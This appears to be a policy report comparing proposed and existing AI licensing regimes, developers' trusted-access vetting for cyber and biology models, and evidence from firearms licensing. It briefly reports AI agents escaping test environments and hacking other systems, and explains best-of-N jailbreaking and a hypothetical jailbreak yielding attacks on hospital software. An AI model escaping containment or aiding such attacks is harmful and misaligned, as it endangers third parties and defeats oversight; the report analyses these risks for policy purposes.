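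SAFE's sponsors describe a lower threshold. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says emergency authority would apply to models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Her office also promises "due process" and civil penalties for violations. "Serious" is a looser standard than a set number of deaths, so officials could act earlier, but companies would find it harder to predict when they would.

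The Senate negotiators also considered a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the three later bills, this proposal would have overridden state AI laws. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a deal still seemed a long way off by October.

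### Permission to develop, and power to shut down

The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permission much earlier. Its main supporters are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence just to work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology improved. Companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their systems and buildings, including data centers.

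The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for the worst offenders and 10-year bans from the industry for individual employees. These might deter people more than fines do, because a rich company can pay a fine but an engineer would have to serve the prison sentence personally. Combined with a threshold that one official can move, they would also make cautious researchers avoid a lot of harmless work. However, a permit to develop addresses the risk that a model could escape during development better than a permit to release does.

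The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting models down after release. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, notes that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favors a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Shutting down a hosted model is technically simple, as Anthropic showed in June. It is harder to decide who may order a shutdown and what evidence they need.

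Other proposals would give officials early access to a model but not necessarily the power to block its release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, would set up testing of frontier models before deployment. Another Senate bill would have given the government 45 days of early access, compared with 30 in the president's executive order, but opponents blocked it in September.

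| Proposal | When it applies | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organizations | Federal government, which must approve the release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models, with no binding federal standards | Independent organizations | Federal government |
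| Ban Superintelligence Act | Before work on "advanced" AI | New department, with full access | The department's secretary, who issues permits |
| Anthropic's draft | When a risk is imminent | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge in Washington |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will hold the majority in the next Congress, which should help MONITOR and SAFE, but President Trump could veto either. SAFE has the advantage of a Republican sponsor, and its text was still open for comment.

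### What American states require

State law is already in force, but it mostly requires disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, for instance, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases each new frontier model, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the report.

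These laws can still affect a release. A company that publishes a promise to test a model for hacking ability and then skips the test has broken the law and may have to pay a penalty. But if it runs the test and honestly reports that the model is dangerous, it may be free to release it. The laws work best on companies that care about their reputations and least well on those content to publish a weak framework and follow it.

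### The European Union can withdraw a model

European law doesn't require approval before release either. The Framework notes that developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce any systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

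The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Article 93, the key provision of the Act, lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

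The Act also gives developers rights that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterward. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

Nobody knows yet how willing the Commission is to use these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).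 The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment before they put a model on the market. If it also covers experiments that damage other people's computers, the EU has the same gap that SAFE is meant to close.

### China requires a filing first

Of these governments, China comes closest to licensing releases today. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which regulators have interpreted broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. Before releasing such a service to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the filing and can reject it, so in practice it works much like a license application.

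A 2024 technical standard specifies what the assessment should contain. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. Without this last limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

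American proposals have struggled to define clear passing grades like these. China can set them partly because its test measures something narrower. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, and a model could answer them all acceptably while being very good at hacking into hospitals. The Chinese system is therefore good evidence that a government can run approvals for many chatbots without stopping its AI industry, but much weaker evidence that approvals can keep dangerous capabilities from attackers.

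The filing rule also doesn't cover companies that build a model for their own use or offer it only to customers abroad. If a service produces illegal content after passing the filing process, its provider must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed a second kind of permit, for exports. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a license to deploy a restricted model overseas. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would follow a simplified procedure. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed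 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API, so on this point it is far narrower than the order against Anthropic. A user in Brazil could keep sending questions to a Chinese model on a server in Shanghai, but the developer might need a license to install the same model on a server in São Paulo.

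### One jailbreak under three laws

Suppose a hosted model has been on sale worldwide for a month when a researcher finds a jailbreak that lets anyone get the model to write working attacks on hospital software. Nobody has used it for an attack yet. The developer can change its classifier the same day, so the law matters mainly if the company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June, or if its fix doesn't work. Suppose also that MONITOR and SAFE have both become law and are fully in force.

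Under MONITOR, the model has already been approved. The jailbreak suggests that the approval was based on a mistake, because the verifiers tested the safeguards and missed it. The government could use its power to block dangerous models, and how quickly it acted would depend on how much evidence it wanted first. Waiting for an independent organization to confirm the jailbreak might take days or weeks. The company would presumably then need approval for the repaired model, with a new round of outside testing, and the wait could easily be longer than the repair. A company that found a jailbreak itself might therefore be tempted to hide it, unless the penalty for doing so was worse than the delay.

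SAFE would probably be faster. Government evaluators would already be inside the company and could try the jailbreak within hours of hearing about it. If they thought the danger was serious and immediate, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order. The company might reply, as Anthropic did in June, that other models could write the same attacks, but this time both sides would have government test results and a published standard to argue about. The same evaluators could test the repair, so the model might return within days if it met the standard.

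SAFE's liability rules might also matter, because they would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rules clearly fit an agent that hacks a hospital by itself. They fit less clearly when a criminal jailbreaks a model to get an attack program and then runs it, since the criminal intended the result even though the developer did not.

In the European Union, the Commission might not hear about the jailbreak from the company. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, and here nobody has been hurt. The Commission could still learn of it from the press or from its scientific panel, which can issue an alert about a systemic risk. It could then evaluate the model and, after giving the company a chance to respond, order it off the market. The company would normally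 have ten working days to reply, so this would take at least two weeks, plus the time needed for a careful evaluation. If the Commission treated the case as urgent, it could act much sooner.

The process for releasing a restricted model again is clearer in Europe than it was in Washington in June. The company can offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make its commitments legally binding and close the case. But an order restricting the model would apply only to the European market. Nothing in the Act would stop an attacker in Ohio from using the model against a hospital in Lyon that had lost access to it.

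## How are users vetted for restricted models?

No American law requires people to get a permit before they use an AI model, but Anthropic and OpenAI now run something close to a permit system. Under "trusted access", a developer relaxes some of a model's safeguards for users who show who they are and why they need the access. A hospital engineer, for example, can then get help with work that the developer blocks for users without it.

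Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model by invitation. In April it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic chose organizations where a successful attack would do the most damage, and by June the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations and individuals would likely need such tools, far too many to select individually.

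OpenAI let people apply for access from early on. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list with OpenAI's program, in which users who passed stricter checks got more capable tools. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding the program in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

On October 6, Anthropic opened its own application process for Mythos and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. The membership figures for both companies predate this, so the current numbers are probably much higher.

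### How an application works

Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a reported flaw in the billing system is real. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the hospital applies once, through an administrator of its account. Anthropic asks for the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and for the administrator's government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. The hospital also describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts, for instance by replacing at least every seven days the keys its programs use to reach the model.

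The hospital must also choose one of three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
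| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access would be enough for this engineer. If the hospital had its own testing team that wanted to write working attacks, it would need Red Team Access and much more evidence. It could submit a recognized security certificate to show that it has a serious security program. It would also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, and show that the testers are qualified. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, so that tier comes closest to an official permit.

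After approval, the hospital's administrator decides which employees get access. In the two higher tiers, those employees must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic therefore vets the hospital and relies on it to vet its employees. This is efficient because the hospital already knows its staff, but Anthropic has to take the hospital's word that it ran the background checks the higher tiers require.

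Approval covers only certain tasks. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. An approved hospital may test its own systems, but a security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days and can still use the public models.

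### OpenAI's rules for individuals

OpenAI's program, now named Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can currently apply only for Blue. They must be adults, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI required existing individual members to have a key by October 1.

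On GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, Blue members face the same safeguards as the public, and only Red members get fewer refusals. The specialized GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Anthropic lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. In April OpenAI was more open than Anthropic, but an independent researcher who wants help from the strongest models may now do better with Anthropic.

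### Biology programs

OpenAI is stricter about biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* application form is only for organizations, and the proposed research must fit the institution's mission. Applicants must have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against malicious insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences, *Request access* adds that institutions should give access only to people with a defined, approved need.

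Accepting only organizations probably excludes fewer legitimate users in biology than it would in cybersecurity. Many good security researchers work alone, whereas people who handle dangerous pathogens usually work in an institution with safety staff. An independent computational biologist would still be excluded, and passing Anthropic's cybersecurity checks wouldn't help, because that program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

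### Why Anthropic keeps data for 30 days

Someone who was honest when they applied can later decide to misuse a model or have their password stolen, so developers also monitor how people use the models. Since June 9, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including those of many business customers whose data it previously didn't store.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as "best-of-N" jailbreaking, are visible only across many requests. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1 in 200 chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 78% chance of at least one success. A classifier that checks each request separately may miss the pattern, which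 is obvious when all 300 requests are viewed together.

Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

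Many business customers objected to the data retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that it overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised to keep none of their data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. In September, Anthropic announced a system that will store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must still accept retention unless their organization has an exemption.

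Under the new system, customers can choose who reviews flagged activity. That should work well against an outsider with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It may work less well when the customer itself is misusing the model.

### Checking nationality

To comply with an order in June, Anthropic had to shut out American users as well as foreign ones because it couldn't tell them apart. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls this a "privacy paradox" in *The Off Switch*, because the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had known more about its users.

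The identity checks for trusted access don't fully solve this problem. Anthropic accepts a driver's license as ID, and the French engineer's Illinois license wouldn't show her citizenship. Even knowing her citizenship wouldn't be enough, because a French citizen with a green card doesn't count as a foreign person under the export rules. Anthropic would need an up-to-date record of each user's immigration status.

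The company could reasonably ask for passports or immigration papers from a few thousand security professionals who want special access. Asking everyone who uses Fable for them, to prepare for an order that might never come again, would harm privacy much more. The company would hold identity documents linked to people's private conversations, which would be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

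Approving whole employers, as Lutnick did on June 26, avoids the problem of vetting each user individually for a restricted model such as Mythos 5. This approach doesn't work for a public model, because many users have no employer to vouch for them.

### Should individuals hold permits?

Some people would go further and require users to hold a permit. Under one proposed "AI driver's license", anyone who wanted to use an advanced model would take an online course and pass a test, which should take 5 to 12 hours. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licenses, and developers would have to turn away anyone without one.

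A test like this measures knowledge. It might prevent accidents, such as an engineer running an AI agent on the wrong hospital's network, but a member of the ransomware gang could study for a day and pass. Driving tests can't screen out people who intend harm either, but they work because most harm on the road is unintended. With a model that writes attack programs, the larger worry is deliberate misuse.

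In 2023 Time published an essay proposing that governments copy the US military's practice of qualifying people, groups and decisions separately. A pilot has to qualify to land on an aircraft carrier, the ship and its pilots also have to qualify together, and a trained weapons officer still needs the captain's permission to launch certain weapons. Under a similar system for AI, an engineer might need one qualification and her hospital another, and someone senior might have to approve each risky task. For the most dangerous uses, such as designing biological agents, each user would also have an identification number so that courts and the police could trace misuse.

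Anthropic's Red Team Access already resembles the military model quite closely, since it requires named teams, evidence of skill and advance approval for each test. The military model is better than a driving test at preventing misuse, because an attacker would have to deceive colleagues and a supervisor as well as an examiner. But it depends on the organization being honest. A criminal group could register a company, appoint one of its members as supervisor and approve its own attacks. The essay concedes that qualifications may only hinder people who intend harm, without stopping them.

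No exam can measure intent directly, so every permit relies on signs of it, such as an employer's reputation or the clean criminal record that many gun buyers have to show. Both signs can be misleading about a particular person, and both favor people who already have a history that someone can check.

### Who gets left out?

Independent researchers often lack that kind of record. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying for access for personal research. The researcher passed the ID check, run by an outside company named Persona, but was still refused. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is one user's account, and the researcher suspected a bug. Such a mistake is hard to correct because OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision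 or explain the checks behind it.

Being denied access to a restricted model matters more when the public models refuse many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. A small hospital with no security team may not know that it could apply for a less restricted model.

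Developers have partly addressed the exclusion problem, which is now smaller for Americans than it was in the spring. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that defenders should have broad access to advanced tools, with more access for those who have earned more trust. Anthropic offers individuals a two-day review. A small testing firm without professional accreditation can qualify for its Red Team Access if the firm is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can document its recent work. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

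Foreign defenders have less reason to be satisfied. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which summarizes press reports, the June expansion of Glasswing went to countries friendly to the United States. None of the 14 countries it names is in Africa or Latin America, although hospitals there use much of the same software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access as well. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's current rules don't mention nationality, but the US government helps review the top tier, which could easily disadvantage a foreign power company.

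### Private companies as gatekeepers

Trusted access also gives AI companies power over an industry in which they compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, were among the first Glasswing partners, while their smaller rivals had to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their own security products, so they may end up deciding whether a competitor gets the best tools.

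Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have refused an applicant for commercial reasons. Developers can see how people use their models and can update the rules within days, while a government office would probably be slower. But an applicant who is refused a government license can usually demand reasons and appeal, whereas both companies reserve broad discretion to withdraw access. Published criteria protect applicants somewhat, and an appeal to an outside body would protect them more, with little risk to security if the reviewers kept the evidence confidential.

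### Stolen and shared accounts

Attackers who can't pass the checks may target someone who has. Willing reports that Anthropic has seen misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials, which it said would be difficult to detect without monitoring.

The risk from stolen accounts grows with the program. Suppose Anthropic approves 1,000 organizations for Red Team Access and each adds the maximum of 75 people. If one account in 1,000 is stolen each year, attackers would get 75 accounts a year that they could use to write exploits. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would get seven or eight.

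Physical security keys are a good way to reduce the risk of account theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the secret needed to log in stays on the device, so an attacker can't easily steal it with a fake login page or copy it to another computer. From December 15, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing even for Defense Access. A key doesn't help if malware controls a user's computer after login, or if the user lends the account to a friend. Both companies forbid sharing access with outsiders, but they need monitoring to detect it.

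### How well does vetting work?

There is little evidence on how well the vetting works. OpenAI tells applicants that it expects the checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it. That is plausible, because forging an ID and inventing an employer take time and leave traces. But the companies' program rules don't include figures on how many applicants they refuse or how many approved users they later remove for misuse. Even those figures would be ambiguous, since a low number of removals could result from effective vetting or from monitoring that misses misuse.

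Users can be approved without properly qualifying. In one known case, OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked users to apply again. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them.

An outside auditor could measure how well vetting works by submitting fake applications, some with forged documents or newly registered shell companies, along with real ones from small and foreign defenders. The share of fakes approved would show how easily an attacker could get access, and the share of real applicants refused would show how much the checks hinder defenders.

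## How does firearms licensing work, and does it reduce harm?

The United States has vetted gun dealers and buyers long enough for researchers to compare deaths before and after the rules changed. The best evidence suggests that killings fall when buyers must get a permit from the police, but most of it comes from two states. Background checks at gun shops have shown less benefit in the same kind of study, perhaps because they require much less of the buyer.

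### The dealer's license and the background check

Anyone who sells guns as a business in the United States needs a federal license from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The applicant submits fingerprints and a photograph, and an ATF investigator usually interviews them in person. ATF must approve applicants who meet the legal conditions. If it refuses an applicant, it must give written reasons, and the applicant can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

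The dealer then has to run a background check on each customer. The customer fills in a form, and the dealer sends the details to the FBI, which searches its records for anything that bars the person from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction. This normally takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, a 2024 study. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead.

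If the FBI finds a disqualifying record, the dealer must refuse the sale. The customer can appeal. The customer may also have committed a crime by lying on the form, but prosecutors rarely pursue these cases. The system led to more than 3 million refused purchases in roughly its first two decades.

Private sales are the big gap in federal law. A person who occasionally sells a gun to a neighbor doesn't need a license and doesn't have to run a background check on the buyer. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended background checks to most private handgun sales, usually by requiring the buyer and seller to go through a licensed dealer.

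### Machine guns and silencers

The National Firearms Act of 1934 sets stricter rules for machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and explosives such as grenades. A federal register lists each item under its owner's name. A buyer must send fingerprints and a photograph to ATF and notify the local police chief or sheriff, and the seller can't hand over the weapon until ATF approves the transfer.

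If a buyer's background check is still unresolved by the fourth business day, the seller can hand over an ordinary rifle anyway. A silencer, however, stays with the seller until ATF approves the transfer, and if ATF refuses, the seller keeps it.

Registered machine guns rarely turn up in crimes, but it is hard to attribute this to registration alone, because civilians have been unable to buy newly made machine guns since 1986 and the older ones have become extremely expensive.

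### State permits to purchase

Some states require a permit before a person may buy a handgun, even from a private seller. Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University who supports these laws, describes two of them in a set of slides, *Evidence You that Handgun Purchaser Licensing and Bans of High-Capacity Magazines* (2022). In Connecticut, a buyer applies in person, gives fingerprints and takes eight hours of safety training. The permit lasts five years, and the authorities revoke it if the holder becomes disqualified. Missouri had a simpler permit until the state abolished it in 2007. The buyer applied to the local sheriff, who ran a background check and issued a permit valid for 30 days.

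If the police refuse a permit, the applicant can't legally buy a handgun from a shop or a neighbor. Connecticut has a state board that hears appeals.

The permit might prevent crimes that a check at the shop would miss. In a "straw purchase", someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who couldn't pass the check. The buyer may hesitate if he first has to give his fingerprints to the police. Fingerprints also make it harder to use a false name. The process often takes days or weeks, which could prevent some suicides, because a person in a crisis may feel differently by the time the permit arrives.

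### The British firearm certificate

In Great Britain, the police issue certificates for rifles and similar guns under the Firearms Act 1968. They must be satisfied that the applicant is fit to be trusted with a gun, would not endanger the public, and has a good reason for owning each one. Officers ask for medical information and normally visit the applicant's home to see where the guns will be kept.

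Hunting deer on land where the applicant has permission to shoot is a good reason, and so is target shooting at an approved club, but self-defense isn't. The certificate lists every gun, so a deer hunter who wants a second rifle has to explain what it is for. A refused applicant in England or Wales can appeal to the Crown Court. The rules for shotguns have traditionally been easier, and nearly all handguns have been illegal since 1997.

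An American buyer who passes the checks doesn't have to explain why they want a gun. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public, so a general rule requiring a "good reason" to own one would be unlikely to survive a court challenge in the US.

Britain has far fewer gun killings than the United States, but the two countries also differ in how many guns they have and in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to firearm certificates. Changes in American state laws allow a better comparison.

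### How to build a comparison state

Suppose a state passes a gun law and killings then fall by 20%. They might have fallen anyway, as they did in most of the country in the 1990s. To estimate what would have happened without the law, researchers often use a "synthetic control", an artificial comparison state built by combining data from several real ones.

*California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) used this method to study two measures that California introduced in 1991. One required background checks for nearly all gun sales, including private ones. The other imposed a ten-year ban on gun possession for people convicted of most types of violent misdemeanor.

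The researchers began with 32 states that had neither measure. They then used a computer to find the mix of those states that best matched California before 1991, both in death rates and in characteristics such as poverty, unemployment and the age of the population. For gun homicides, the best match was mostly Virginia, with some Louisiana, Georgia and Wisconsin. The example below uses the real weights but invented homicide rates to show the arithmetic for a single year after the law.

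| State | Weight in synthetic California | Gun homicides per 100,000 people (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 56.6% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Louisiana | 25.9% | 12 | 3.1 |
| Georgia | 10.1% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Wisconsin | 7.3% | 3 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic California | | | 7.5 |

If the real California had a rate of 6.5 that year, the estimated effect would be one fewer death per 100,000 people. The weights stay fixed after 1991, so researchers can't adjust the mix later to get the result they want. But they choose which states and characteristics to start with, and critics usually attack those choices.

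Finally, the researchers check whether the gap could be due to chance. They pretend that each of the other states passed the law in 1991, build a synthetic version of each, and measure the gaps. Since none of these states passed it, their gaps show how far a state can drift from its synthetic version for unrelated reasons. If many of the gaps are as large as California's, then California's gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

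### Connecticut's permit law

Connecticut began requiring handgun permits in October 1995. *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the rate of gun homicides over the next ten years was 40% lower than it would have been without the law. *Governing* put this at 296 fewer deaths.

Homicides without guns did not fall relative to the comparison. This is a useful check because a stronger economy or better policing should reduce stabbings as well as shootings, while a handgun permit requirement should mainly affect shootings.

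The size of the effect is less certain. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a 2022 review, notes that the researchers also used a simpler method, comparing the change in Connecticut with the unweighted change in other states. This method showed a smaller drop. The synthetic Connecticut was a mix of Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California. California already required checks on private sales, and Maryland began requiring them in 1996, so the study partly compared a permit with a weaker check rather than with no check.

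NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, was harsher. In *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), it accused the researchers of having "cherry-picked years and fished for convenient variables".

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues later tested the first part of that complaint in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020), which followed Connecticut for 22 years instead of ten. They found that gun homicides were 27.8% lower than expected, so the choice of years matters, but a substantial drop remains. According to Webster's slides, none of the 32 comparison states had a larger drop. If the law had done nothing and Connecticut were just one of 33 similar states, it would have had about a 3% chance of having the largest drop.

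Gun suicides in Connecticut were also 23.2% to 40.5% lower than expected. Suicides make up more than half of American gun deaths, so even a 23.2% reduction would matter if the law caused it.

### Missouri's repeal

Missouri stopped requiring a permit to buy a handgun in August 2007. *Effects of the repeal of Missouri's handgun purchaser licensing law on homicides* (2014), by Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, compared Missouri's homicide rates with those of other states, adjusting for changes in poverty, unemployment, crime, imprisonment, policing and other laws. Death certificates through 2010 showed a 23% rise in gun homicides associated with the repeal, and no change in other homicides. Police data through 2012 showed a 16% rise in murders of all kinds. The researchers estimated that these increases amounted to 55 to 63 more killings a year. The journal published a correction two months after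 the paper, so the exact figures need some caution.

McCourt and colleagues reanalyzed Missouri using a synthetic control and more years of data, and found a 47.3% rise in gun homicides, about twice the earlier estimate. But homicides without guns also rose, by 18.1%. Ending the handgun permit is unlikely to have caused that increase, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent.

Relying on the 47% figure would be unwise. If that other cause raised both kinds of homicide by 18.1%, gun homicides rose by about another 25% on top of it (1.473 / 1.181 ≈ 1.25). This rough estimate is close to the 23% in the first study and to the 27% that Webster's slides cite from a third study with different methods.

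One possible cause is another 2007 change to Missouri law, which widened the right to use deadly force in self-defense. There is fairly good evidence that the broadest laws of this kind, known as "stand your ground" laws, lead to more homicides. The 2014 study tried to adjust for other policies, but when a state changes two gun laws in the same year, nobody can separate their effects using data from that state alone.

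Still, the evidence from Connecticut and Missouri is more convincing together than separately. Relative to comparison states, killings fell when Connecticut introduced a permit requirement and rose when Missouri abolished its own. A single unrelated cause would have had to push killings in opposite directions in the two states, in different decades.

There is also some evidence of how the permits worked. When police recover a gun at a crime scene less than a year after its sale, a straw purchase is a likely explanation. According to Webster's slides, the number of these guns doubled in Missouri after the repeal and fell by 76% in Maryland after the state adopted a permit law. In Baltimore, 40% of people on parole or probation said the new law had made it harder to get a gun.

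### Background checks without a permit

California's 1991 measures had no such effect. Over the following ten years, gun homicides averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people in both the real and the synthetic California. Seventeen of the 32 comparison states did better than California relative to their own synthetic versions, which puts California near the middle.

Gun suicides were 10.9% lower than expected, but suicides by other means were also 7% lower, so most of the drop in gun suicides probably had little to do with guns.

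The homicide result also varies with the length of the study period. After five years, California's rate was 11.8% higher than its synthetic version's, but after 15 years it was 2.9% lower. Gun killings in California had risen steeply before 1993 and then fell steeply, so a five-year study would have covered mostly the peak.

Mark Pennak, president of the gun-rights group Maryland Shall Issue, used the California study to argue against a Maryland bill (*Written Testimony of Mark W. Pennak*, 2020). He told legislators that background checks beyond the federal ones do "nothing to promote public safety", which is a stronger claim than the study makes. In 1990 the main national index gave access to only about a quarter of criminal records, so many people who should have failed a check would have passed. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues also cite evidence that some sellers ignored such laws.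 When Colorado, Delaware and Washington extended checks to private sales, the number of checks rose only in Delaware.

The measures may also have affected too few people for the effect to show. They led to about 1,250 more refused handgun purchases a year. Even if one in 50 of those buyers would otherwise have killed someone with the gun, which is surely too high an estimate, the refusals would have prevented only 25 deaths a year in a state with roughly 2,300 gun homicides. That drop of about 1% would be worthwhile, but this method could not detect it.

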